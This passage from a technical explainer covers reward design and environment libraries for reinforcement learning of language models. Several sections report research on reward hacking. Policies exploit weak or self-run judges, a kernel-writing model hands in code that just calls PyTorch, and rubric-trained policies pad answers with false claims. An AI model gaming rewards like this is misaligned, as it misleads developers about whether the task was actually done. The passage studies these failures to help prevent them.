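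Other teams train a model specifically to verify answers. Gupta and Joshi's survey compares several of these models, which improve verification accuracy more than they improve the trained policy. xVerify, for example, is far more accurate than Math-Verify at recognising correct answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, runs only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The order makes sense because the rules take little compute and settle the easy cases, so the model looks only for correct answers that they missed. If the model also rejects a correct answer, the reward is no worse than with the rules alone. But any error it adds is a false positive, and the TinyV paper doesn't report how often that happens. Some judges are so easy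 to fool that they approve a reply consisting of a single colon.

### Rubrics in place of an answer key

Open questions often have no single answer to compare with. A rubric lists criteria instead, each with a weight, and a judge decides which ones the response meets. One of the two methods that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested takes the weighted share as the reward:

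R = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

An ordinary verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as "the answer is 14".

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric has seven criteria. With the weights from the experiments, they add up to 5.3:

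- 1.0 each for applying the formula and for recommending about 150 mEq
- 0.7 each for explaining the partial dose, for using the patient's data, and for showing the working and then noting the lower dose
- 0.3 for interpreting the blood values
- 0.9 for mentioning the risk of overcorrection

A reply might get the calculation right but then recommend the full 780 mEq, five times the reference dose. It meets the criteria for the formula and the patient's data, so it scores 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32. A lenient judge would also give credit for the working, although the reply never mentions a lower dose, and the reward would rise to 0.45. The weighted sum gives partial credit even when one mistake ruins the answer, which a gate on the dose criterion would prevent.

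Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To compare sources of rubrics, they used 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which doctors wrote grading criteria, and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
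| Judge's rating after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

In the three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up scores for each criterion. Using only a rubric worked about as well as using only a reference answer, and using both added roughly four points. Rubrics written by people did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, so experts seem to be needed for the answers rather than the criteria.

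These scores probably overstate the method's benefit. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would also score well on the test. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, is less exposed to this problem because it is multiple-choice. On it, the best rubric method beat plain ratings by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

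Two changes to the rubric's design had little effect on the score. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing all the criteria about mistakes to avoid left it unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at writing criteria about mistakes because this requires predicting how a response will go wrong.

Splitting a judgement into parts can also make it less noisy. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a judge's errors on K separate items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). With ten items that is 0.025, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for a single yes-or-no verdict. Errors on the same response are rarely independent, so the real benefit is smaller. Partial credit also brings back a bias, because a response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3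 even if the user needed all three.

In one experiment, a judge with a checklist supplied the reward during training on instructions that code can check, such as length limits and forbidden words. Scores rose by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following graded by exact rules.

In one experiment, the policy acted as its own judge, and its IFEval score dropped from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. When the same weights both write and grade the answers, training can raise the reward by making the grading more lenient, until the judge approves almost everything. Preventing this required extra training on correctly labelled judgements and a penalty for approving too much.

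### What a policy learns from a weak judge

GPT-4o-mini is a popular judge because it is cheap. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what a policy learns from it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

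Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria and wrongly accepted 10.3%. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% and wrongly accepted 4.8%. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers identified the criteria the policy had newly gained credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
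|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 10.3% figure covers all criteria on responses written before training, while the 65% figure covers only what the policy had just learned to get credit for. Training favours anything that earns credit, including the judge's mistakes, and as real improvement slows, those mistakes make up more of the gain. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

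On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained on the strong judge was still improving at the end.

The weak judge made about seven times as many wrong awards as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake. In roughly a third of its wrong awards, the weak judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, as with the working in the bicarbonate example. In another third, it credited something the response had only implied or left out. In the rest, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

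A panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how likely the policy was to write the same responses without the rubric. As long as training taught the qualities specified in the rubric, this probability rose relative to the probability with the rubric. The relative probability closely followed the panel's scores, and under the weak judge it peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's own score was at or near its highest at the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

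*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately added known biases to judges to see when a policy would exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the result, so it could distinguish between failed attempts that an answer check would all score zero. DeepSeek tried this early in R1's development and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, lists the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge. Using a model to judge them invites reward hacking and requires retraining that model.

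Gupta and Joshi collected results that support the worry about hacking. In one experiment, 43% of the reward that a policy had gained from a process reward model disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses, because the model had been rewarding wording as well as logic. In another, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained on such a reward fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K. The same study found that it was safer to use the process reward model only when every rollout in a group had failed the answer check. The step scores then never compete with a correct answer, so training can't favor good-looking steps over correct answers.

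### Rewards from the policy's own probabilities

Another approach keeps the answer key and drops the verifier. Suppose the policy has written its reasoning z for a prompt x and is about to give its answer, and the key is y*. An exact-match check would return 1 if the policy goes on to write y* and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all the answers the policy might give, this reward is

1 × π(y*|x, z) + 0 × (1 − π(y*|x, z)) = π(y*|x, z)

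The trainer can compute this probability without sampling an answer. If a piece of reasoning leads to the correct answer 30% of the time, its reward is always 0.3, whereas a check would give it 1 on some tries and 0 on others. A method called VeriFree uses this reward, which needs no extraction rules or judge.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.35. RLPR, a related method, instead takes the mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in this example. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's score ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one.

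These rewards have the same weakness as an exact string match. If the key is "heart attack" and the reasoning leads to "myocardial infarction", the key gets a low probability, so good reasoning receives little reward. Adding equivalent answers to the key helped VeriFree only slightly. Both methods still need someone to have written the reference answer. A few methods remove that requirement, for example by treating the policy's most common answer as the key.

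### Can a model trick a compiler?

Learned rewards can go wrong in many ways, so a program that runs the code or checks the proof looks safe. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

A check can make no error and still reward a model that hasn't done the task. In *Kevin* (2025), researchers trained models to write CUDA kernels (programs that run directly on Nvidia's graphics chips) to replace operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A 7-billion-parameter model often handed in code that just called the PyTorch version it was supposed to replace. The code ran and its output was correct, so it earned a reward. Neither the compiler nor the tests checked whether the model had written a kernel.

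GRPO made the problem worse. When every honest attempt in a group fails, only the attempt that copies PyTorch gets a positive reward, and training reinforces it as strongly as it would a real solution. The team switched to a stronger model that could solve more of the tasks honestly, but it sometimes rewrote only the trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. The team eventually gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

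So the claim about compilers is true but doesn't support the conclusion. A reward can fail because the checker gets a verdict wrong, or because a correct verdict answers the wrong question:

| Reward | The checker gets it wrong | The checker is right, but the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Rejects 0.5 when the key is 1/2 | The key itself contains a mistake |
| Unit tests | A correct program times out on a slow machine | No test covers an empty list |
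| Formal proof | A bug in the proof checker, which is rare | The formal statement doesn't match the original problem |
| Rubric | The judge gives credit for half a criterion | No criterion penalises false statements |

Better checkers help only with the middle column. Lean is about as reliable as a checker can be, but an audit that Gupta and Joshi summarise found 4,833 flaws in five benchmarks of formal mathematics. Some statements were trivially true, and others couldn't be proved.

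Mahmoud and colleagues measured the same distinction for rubrics. They had the panel of three models compare the responses of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it wasn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

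The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, with one training run per setting and models as the final graders, but it fits the finding by Gunjal and colleagues that criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to training.

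Developers can compare a rubric or test suite with the verdicts it produces to find out whether an error lies in the specification or in how it was applied. A reward model has no written specification, so when it scores a worse answer higher, developers can't check a text to see whether it misapplied a standard or learned the wrong one. They usually collect more comparisons and train it again.

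## How the verifiers library builds an environment

An environment is the code that loads a task, gives the model its tools, runs the attempt, records what happened and scores the rollout with a reward function. The verifiers library supplies the parts that most environments share, so an author mainly writes the tasks and their scoring.

The library's first release was on 28 January 2025, three days after Will Brown published his GSM8K script. It now belongs to Prime Intellect, where Brown leads applied research. The package page, *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026), dates the latest full release to 3 November 2026 and labels the software beta. Its MIT license lets anyone use, change and sell the code.

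The library has had two main designs, v0 and v1. These names don't match the release numbers. The current design, v1, came out in July 2026 with release 0.2.0, and there is no stable release 1.0 yet.

### The first design: one object for everything

In v0, an environment was a single Python object. Prime Intellect's *Overview* of v0, which now opens with a deprecation warning, lists its three parts: a dataset of task inputs, a harness for the model, and a set of reward functions held in the Rubric class. A developer wrote a function called `load_environment` that combined these and returned the object.

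The library had a ready-made class for each common kind of interaction:

- `SingleTurnEnv` sent one prompt and scored one reply.
- `MultiTurnEnv` alternated between the model and the environment. The author wrote a method that read the conversation so far and returned the next message, such as the result of a move in a game.
- `ToolEnv` ran Python functions when the model called them. The rollout ended when the model replied without calling a tool or reached the turn limit.
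- `StatefulToolEnv` was for tools that need something separate for each rollout, such as a database connection. The model saw a tool called `run_code` that took only code, and the environment added the session ID before running it.

All four used the same loop, and `SingleTurnEnv` was `MultiTurnEnv` with a limit of one turn. The environment sent the conversation to the model, worked out a response, added it to the conversation and called the model again. When the loop ended, the `Rubric` class ran the reward functions and added up their weighted scores.

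### Why the bundle came apart

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run their own loop, deciding when to call the model, run commands and edit files. When a conversation gets too long, many of them replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. Some also start subagents, which work on part of the task in separate conversations. An environment that must run the loop itself can't easily contain such a program.

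In the conference talk *Modern Post-Training*, Brown (2026) recalls that v0 worked well while the main challenge was moving from single answers to tool use. It then had to be extended repeatedly to support command-line agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. Developers want to train the model in the same program that users will run, so rewriting each agent as a v0 loop would have defeated the purpose.

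Bundling tasks with agents also multiplied the maintenance work. With ten collections of tasks and five agents, giving every combination its own environment would mean maintaining fifty pieces of software, compared with fifteen if the tasks and agents are separate.

### Taskset, harness and runtime

Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* therefore splits the environment into three parts. The taskset contains the tasks, with their data, tools and scoring. The harness is the program in which the model works on a task. The runtime is where that program executes. The addition questions from the earlier example can run in the `null` harness, which has no tools, or in Kimi Code, a full coding agent, without changing the taskset. To run Terminal-Bench 2 with Codex, a user writes a short configuration file that names the model, the taskset and the harness. To switch to another agent, the user edits the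 harness entry.

Environment developers have to decide which tools belong to the task and which to the agent. Prime Intellect's *BYO Harness*, a guide to an earlier form of v1, uses the example of Wikispeedia, a game in which the player follows links from one Wikipedia article to reach another. The tools `click_link` and `go_back` define the game, so they belong to the taskset. A file editor that comes with a coding agent belongs to the harness. In the current version, the harness connects to the taskset's tools, which run as MCP servers. Prime Intellect's *Harnesses* shows the flags that mark whether a harness supports MCP tools or a simulated user, and the library checks these flags against what the taskset needs.

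Passing this check doesn't make scores from two harnesses comparable. In the `null` harness, a model might answer "14" and earn the full reward. Inside a coding agent, the same model might end with "I ran the calculation and got 14", which the exact-match function rejects. A score therefore depends on the harness and taskset as well as the model, so comparisons between models should keep the harness fixed.

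The runtime has three main methods: run a command, read a file and write a file. Prime Intellect's *Architecture* describes three kinds:

- The subprocess runtime starts ordinary processes on the user's machine. It is meant for debugging, because one rollout can change the harness's configuration files and so affect the others.
- The Docker runtime puts each rollout in a container on the same machine.
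- Sandbox runtimes use remote machines from Prime Intellect or another provider, such as Modal. They are meant for training and large evaluations.

In v0, developers had to start each environment's sandboxes, handle their failures and clean up afterwards. The library now does this. Mistakes in this work can affect training as much as a bad reward function can. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes an example from OpenEnv, another open library. Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, was training a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When rendering timed out or a scorer was unavailable, the reward was 0, the same as for a bad painting. He changed the code to return no score in those cases and left those attempts out of the group.

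### The interception server

A coding agent doesn't normally report the data a trainer needs, and changing every agent's source code would be a lot of work. But agents reach their model through a web API at an address the user can set, so the library sets it to the address of its own interception server. This server forwards the agent's requests to the model and passes the replies back, which gives the library access to every exchange while the agent runs as usual.

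The server also gives the library some control over the rollout. It can set the sampling temperature even if the harness has no option for it, and it can change tool results, which helps prevent reward hacking. For example, if an agent is supposed to fix a bug and a web search turns up the published fix, the server could remove that result.

By default, one server handles 32 rollouts, so 1,000 simultaneous rollouts need 32 servers. The library starts and stops servers as demand changes.

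Agents use different request formats. Claude Code requires Anthropic's Messages API and Codex requires OpenAI's Responses API, while other programs use OpenAI's older Chat Completions. Prime Intellect calls these formats dialects and has an adapter for each. The adapter recognises the format from the path of the request, such as `/v1/messages`, and converts the content to the library's own message types. A reward function can then read `trace.last_reply` in the same way, whichever agent produced it.

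In an evaluation, the server then relays requests and replies unchanged. In training, it has to keep track of tokens, because agents work with text and the trainer needs the exact tokens the policy sampled. Converting tokens to text and back can change them. For example, a policy might write "unhappy" as the two tokens "un" and "happy", while splitting the text again gives the single token "unhappy". The trainer would then calculate the probability of a token the policy never sampled. The template that formats a conversation can cause the same problem by removing a line break.

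Prime Intellect's separate renderers library avoids this. It converts the conversation to tokens, sends those to vLLM, an open-source program for running models, and gets back the exact tokens of the reply with their log probabilities. It reuses those tokens in later turns instead of converting the text again. Brown reports that the numerical errors from mismatched tokens are especially subtle late in large training runs. He also notes that an API that hides the model's reasoning can't supply the log probabilities of the hidden tokens, so such a model can be used for evaluation but not for this kind of training.

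### The trace as a graph of messages

The library stores the server's records in a trace. In v0, these records were a list of prompt-completion pairs, one per model call. Since an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each call, the first message appeared in every pair, the second in almost every pair, and so on.

Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. The pair for turn k then contains k thousand tokens, and a rollout of N turns takes up

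1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 thousand tokens

In v1, each message appears once, with a link to the message before it, so the same rollout takes up N thousand tokens:

| Turns | v0 | v1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 5.5 |
| 100 | 5,050,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 50.5 |
| 500 | 125,250,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 250.5 |

The difference matters more when each token comes with other data. Some models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and the trainer may need a record of which ones were used. Brown notes that these records can take far more space than the tokens and their log probabilities.

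Linked messages form a graph, which can also represent conversations that split. In Prime Intellect's example of compaction, an agent works until it reaches its limit. The harness asks the model for a summary, then starts again with the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) and a new user message that contains the summary. The two conversations have only the system prompt in common:

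| Branch | Messages in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, task, work with tools, request for a summary, summary |
| 2 | System prompt, message with the summary, more work, final answer |

A branch is any path through the graph from a first message to a last one, and each branch becomes a separate training sample. For example, an agent with a limit of 100,000 tokens could do 250,000 tokens of work by compacting twice. The trace would have three branches, each short enough to train on. Subagents also produce branches, because their conversations don't continue the main one.

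The model writes the summary itself, so training can also improve how it summarises. But the reward for the final result doesn't show which branch deserves credit. For example, the first branch might contain excellent work but end with a summary that leaves out the one fact the second branch needed.

### One task from loading to reward

Take the question "What is 7 + 7?", with Codex as the harness and Docker as the runtime.

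1. An evaluation command or prime-rl, Prime Intellect's trainer, starts several worker processes, and each worker loads the taskset and the harness. The taskset's `load()` method builds a task with the prompt "What is 7 + 7?" and the answer 14.
2. A worker starts a container for the rollout, and the harness's `setup` method installs Codex in it.
3. The `launch` method starts Codex with the prompt, the model's name and the address of the interception server. In Prime Intellect's sample harness, `launch` receives the whole data row, which here includes the answer, but passes only the prompt to the agent.
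4. Codex sends a request to `/v1/responses`. The interception server forwards it to the model, returns the reply and adds both to the trace.
5. If the reply asks for a command, Codex runs it in the container and sends the result in a new request. Otherwise it stops.
6. The reward function compares the last reply with "14", and the library adds 1.0 or 0.0 to the trace.
7. After an evaluation, the library saves the trace in a file along with the configuration. In training, prime-rl takes the tokens, log probabilities and reward from the trace.

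The `load()` method can build tasks one at a time, so an evaluation of five tasks builds only five. It can also generate tasks endlessly, such as addition questions. According to Prime Intellect, an endless taskset has to produce the same sequence every time because each worker runs `load()` separately. If the tasks involve randomness, the author has to fix the random seed.

### Evaluation, training and synthetic data

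Only step 7 depends on what the rollouts are for. An evaluation averages the rewards over many tasks. Training compares rollouts for the same task and changes the model's weights. To make synthetic data, a developer runs a strong model on the tasks, keeps the traces with high rewards, and trains another model to imitate them. Prime Intellect's *Env* includes a `best-of-n` option for this. It makes n attempts at each task, marks the one with the highest reward, and records whether any attempt reached a chosen threshold. Developers can use the same records to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

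A company can therefore write its tasks once, compare several commercial models on them, and then decide whether training an open model is worth the cost. Brown points out that the evaluation may also lead to a better prompt or harness without any training.

Sharing the code also has a risk. As with the HealthBench judge, a policy that exploits a faulty reward function also scores well in any evaluation that uses the same function, even on separate test tasks. In v0, if an author supplied no evaluation dataset, Prime Intellect's code evaluated on the training data. A more informative evaluation uses other tasks with their own tests. One example run for v1 trains the model GLM-4.5-Air on ScaleSWE, a collection of programming tasks, and evaluates it on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of fixing software bugs.

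### Several agents in one environment

Release 0.3.0, in August 2026, extended the design to tasks with more than one agent. Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL* defines an agent as a model with a harness and a runtime. A class called `Env` determines which agents run and in what order. Each agent run has its own trace, and all the traces from one run of the `Env` make up an episode.

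One built-in `Env` adds a judge that can execute code. Tests for a programming task sometimes require a particular implementation detail and reject a correct solution that works differently. The judge can explore the code, look at the failing tests and overrule them. This should reduce false negatives, but the judge can also introduce false positives.

In another, one agent writes a problem and several others try to solve it. If a share p of the solvers succeeds, the author of the problem gets the reward

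4 × p × (1 − p)

With four solvers, the reward is 0 if none or all succeed, 0.75 if one or three succeed, and 1 if two succeed. The reward is higher for problems whose groups contain both successes and failures, which are the ones GRPO can learn from. But it doesn't distinguish hard problems from ambiguous ones, so a question with two defensible answers could also split the solvers evenly and earn its author the full reward.

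### How OpenEnv and NeMo Gym divide the work

OpenEnv standardises how an agent connects to an environment. The environment runs as a server, usually in a container, and a client controls it. As Hugging Face's *Concepts* explains, the client calls `reset()` to start an episode and `step()` to take an action. Each step returns an observation, a reward and whether the episode is over. The environment's author defines the actions, such as a five-letter guess in Wordle or a change to a calendar, and writes the scoring code, which runs inside the environment.

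This is the classic interface of reinforcement learning, and it suits games and simulations well. The client, such as a trainer, has to manage the agent's loop and the model calls itself. Some OpenEnv environments also offer their tools through MCP, which lets outside agents use them. Others, such as Wordle, don't, so a user has to check each one.

NVIDIA's NeMo Gym divides an environment into servers that communicate over HTTP. The agent server runs the harness. The model server gives access to the policy and can return token IDs and log probabilities. The resources server provides the task's tools and scores the result, and an environment server coordinates the other three. NVIDIA's *Architecture* gives four reasons for this design. Each server has its own Python packages, so an agent and a task can depend on conflicting versions of the same library. A server that runs slow tests can get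 more processes without changes to the others. The same servers work for evaluation and with every supported training framework. Because those frameworks already serve their policy over HTTP, the model server can call it like any other model.

NVIDIA's system now lets users swap agents or tasks through configuration, as verifiers v1 does, but it started from the opposite design. The environment controlled everything in v0 of verifiers, whereas the agent did in NVIDIA's earlier version. In the maths example in NVIDIA's *System Design*, which describes that version, the agent server opened the session, called the model and the calculator, and then requested its own verification. A new environment server now opens the session, starts the agent, closes the session and only then requests the score.

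| | verifiers v1 | OpenEnv | NeMo Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it standardises | Classes for tasks, harnesses and runtimes, and the trace | The calls `reset`, `step` and `state` | The servers and the order of their calls |
| What runs the agent's loop | The harness | The client | The agent server |
| How the parts communicate | Model calls through the interception server, taskset tools through MCP | HTTP or WebSocket | HTTP |
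| Where scoring happens | The task's reward functions | Inside the environment | The resources server or the task's own tests |

Verifiers, OpenEnv and NeMo Gym all lock users in to some extent. Tasks for verifiers must inherit from its Python classes, and installing the library also installs Prime Intellect's packages for sandboxes and network tunnels, even for someone who only uses Docker. Users can still run everything on other machines, but the easiest setup uses Prime Intellect's paid services. An OpenEnv environment is easy to host anywhere because it is a container with a small web interface, but a client written for one environment's actions won't work with another's. In NeMo Gym, an environment server can direct only agents that support sessions, and other agents still use the older arrangement.

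Adapters make it easier to switch libraries. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem* lists support for OpenEnv and several other libraries, with more than 1,000 community environments in total. The verifiers library has early support for OpenEnv and NeMo Gym. It fully supports Harbor, a format in which each task is a folder with its own tests, and NeMo Gym can run Harbor folders too. So Harbor is probably the safest choice for an author who doesn't want to depend on one library, as long as tests can score the tasks in a container.

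### What a fast-changing interface costs

The exact-match check shows how much authors have had to rewrite. The comparison has hardly changed, but the library has passed its data to the function in three different ways:

| Version | First line of the function |
|---|---|
| v0 | `async def correct_answer(completion, answer)` |
| v1, May 2026 | `async def exact(task, state)` |
| v1, July 2026 | `async def exact_match(self, trace)` |

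Prime Intellect's *Verifiers v0.1.14 Release Notes* (2026) announced the first v1 interface on 7 May. A week later, the library made its configuration stricter and began rejecting one way of attaching objects to a task (Prime Intellect, *Verifiers v0.1.15.dev4 Release Notes*, 2026). On 25 May, the command for creating a new environment went back to producing a v0 template by default (Prime Intellect, *Verifiers v0.1.15.dev10 Release Notes*, 2026). The July rewrite replaced the May interface, which *BYO Harness* had recommended for new environments that needed a separate harness. Anyone who followed that advice had to port their code again within about two months.

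The vocabulary also changed. Prime Intellect's July *Overview* of v1 defines an environment as a taskset combined with a harness, while its current documentation defines it as one or more agents and the control flow among them. Someone searching for help can easily find a page whose terms apply to a different version.

OpenEnv has similar problems on a smaller scale. Its *Concepts* page lists a `done` field for the end of an episode, but the sample loop on the same page reads `terminated`. The maintainers warn that the documentation for the development version may not match the stable release.

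Environments written for v0 still work for now, but Prime Intellect has frozen the v0 code and plans to remove it. After release 1.0, users will still be able to run v0 environments locally by installing an earlier version of the library, but without active maintenance or v1 features such as branches.

Pinning the library's version isn't enough to reproduce a result. Release 0.4.1 accepts any version of Math-Verify from 0.8.0 onwards, so two people who install it months apart can get different answer checkers. Recording the exact version of every package lets others install the same ones. It also helps to put the check in an ordinary function that doesn't depend on the library, and connect the two with a few lines of code. When the interface changes, only those lines need rewriting.

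## How open trainers turn rewards into weight updates

Once an environment has scored a batch of rollouts, a trainer uses the scores to update the policy's weights. The update formula is short, but it is hard to keep expensive chips busy and to make sure that the numbers in the formula match what the policy did.

### The loop and its slowest part

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open training libraries, breaks down one step of the standard GRPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's own library:

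1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts.
2. An inference server, a program built to run models quickly, generates several rollouts for each prompt.
3. Reward functions score the rollouts.
4. The trainer computes the advantages.
5. It computes the gradient.
6. It changes the weights.
7. It copies the new weights to the inference server, so that the next rollouts come from the new policy.

Step 2 takes most of the time because the policy has to generate tokens one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. In step 5 the whole output already exists, so the trainer can process all its tokens in parallel.

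Hugging Face estimates the generation time for 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips:

| Tokens per rollout | Tokens in the batch | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 million | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 | 4 million | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 | 16 million | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

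Eight chips would cut the longest time to about 28 minutes if the work divided evenly, but it usually doesn't. Rollouts for the same prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the shortest takes 20 seconds and the longest almost 11 minutes. Running more copies of the model doesn't speed up the longest rollout, and GRPO can't compute the group's advantages until it finishes. Agents make the problem worse because they also wait for tools.

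### Training on slightly old rollouts

All 16 libraries deal with this using the same basic method, asynchronous training. Some chips only generate rollouts and others only train, with a buffer of finished rollouts between them. The inference server produces the next batch while the trainer works on the current one.

Splitting the chips between generation and training helps because a few long rollouts would otherwise leave the rest of the cluster idle. If generation kept every chip busy, the split would gain little, since the same chips could take turns generating and training. Taking turns still makes sense for small runs, which may not have chips to spare for a second group.

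The libraries differ in how far generation can run ahead of training. Some prepare a single batch in advance. Prime Intellect's prime-rl and the asynchronous mode of verl, a trainer that began at ByteDance, allow several. PipelineRL, from the software company ServiceNow, generates continuously and sets no limit on the size of its buffer.

Sending new weights to the server typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with generation time. Handling unfinished rollouts is harder. Most libraries pause generation at a boundary, such as the end of a request or batch, before updating the weights. PipelineRL swaps the weights between tokens, so a rollout can start under one version of the policy and end under another.

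In asynchronous training, the policy has changed by the time the trainer uses a rollout, so the data is stale. Hugging Face explains that TRL's asynchronous trainers discard samples that lag behind the policy by more than `max_staleness` weight updates. A strict limit could bias the training data toward shorter solutions, because long rollouts are the most likely to arrive too late.

### Importance weights and clipping

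Trainers use importance weights to correct for stale data, which are rollouts from an older policy. Suppose a policy can reply only "yes", which earns 1, or "no", which earns 0. The old policy said "yes" half the time, and the current one says it 80% of the time. Rollouts from the old policy have an average reward of 0.5, but the current policy's average is 0.8. The trainer divides each reply's current probability by its old one, so each "yes" gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and each "no" gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, which matches the current policy's average.

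GRPO and PPO compute this ratio for each token and limit its effect:

ratio = π_current(token) / π_old(token)

objective = min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

π_old is the policy that generated the token, and both probabilities take the prompt and the earlier tokens as given. A is the rollout's advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Training maximises the average of this objective over tokens.

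Take a token that had a probability of 0.20 when the policy generated it, with ε = 0.2:

| Current probability | Ratio | Advantage | Objective | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | Makes the token more likely |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | Makes the token more likely |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | Makes the token less likely |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.8 | None |

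In the second and fifth rows, the probability has moved far enough in the right direction, so the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. In the third and fourth rows, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so the token still contributes a gradient that can correct it.

The exact weight for a whole rollout is the product of its token ratios, but a thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, so a few rollouts would dominate the batch. Using a separate ratio for each token avoids this, but the correction is only approximate because it doesn't account for the earlier tokens also having come from the old policy.

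Stale data also interferes with clipping. AsyncWebRL's *Async System Design*, the documentation of a system for training web agents, notes that the probability ratio combines how far the policy moved before the current update with how far it has moved during it. If earlier updates have already raised a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.26, its ratio is 1.3 before the current update starts. With a positive advantage, clipping then immediately removes the token's contribution to the update.

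Decoupled PPO, a variant for asynchronous training, separates the correction for staleness from clipping by adding a third policy between the old and the current one. If this middle policy is the one at the start of the update, the token gets a fixed weight of 0.26 / 0.20 = 1.3 for staleness. Clipping applies only to the change from 0.26, so the token keeps contributing until its probability reaches 0.312. In *A-3PO*, Li, Wu and Shen (2026) credit this separation with making training on stale data more stable. Their method approximates the middle policy to save time.

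NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO*, a guide to its NeMo RL trainer, lists importance-sampling correction as "required for convergence". The newer *Train with Single-Controller (Async GRPO and PPO)* tells users to enable the correction whenever their settings allow stale data.

### Recording exact tokens and probabilities

The ratio makes sense only if both probabilities belong to the same token. As the "unhappy" example showed, converting text back into tokens can break this match, so the inference server has to record the token IDs and their probabilities during generation.

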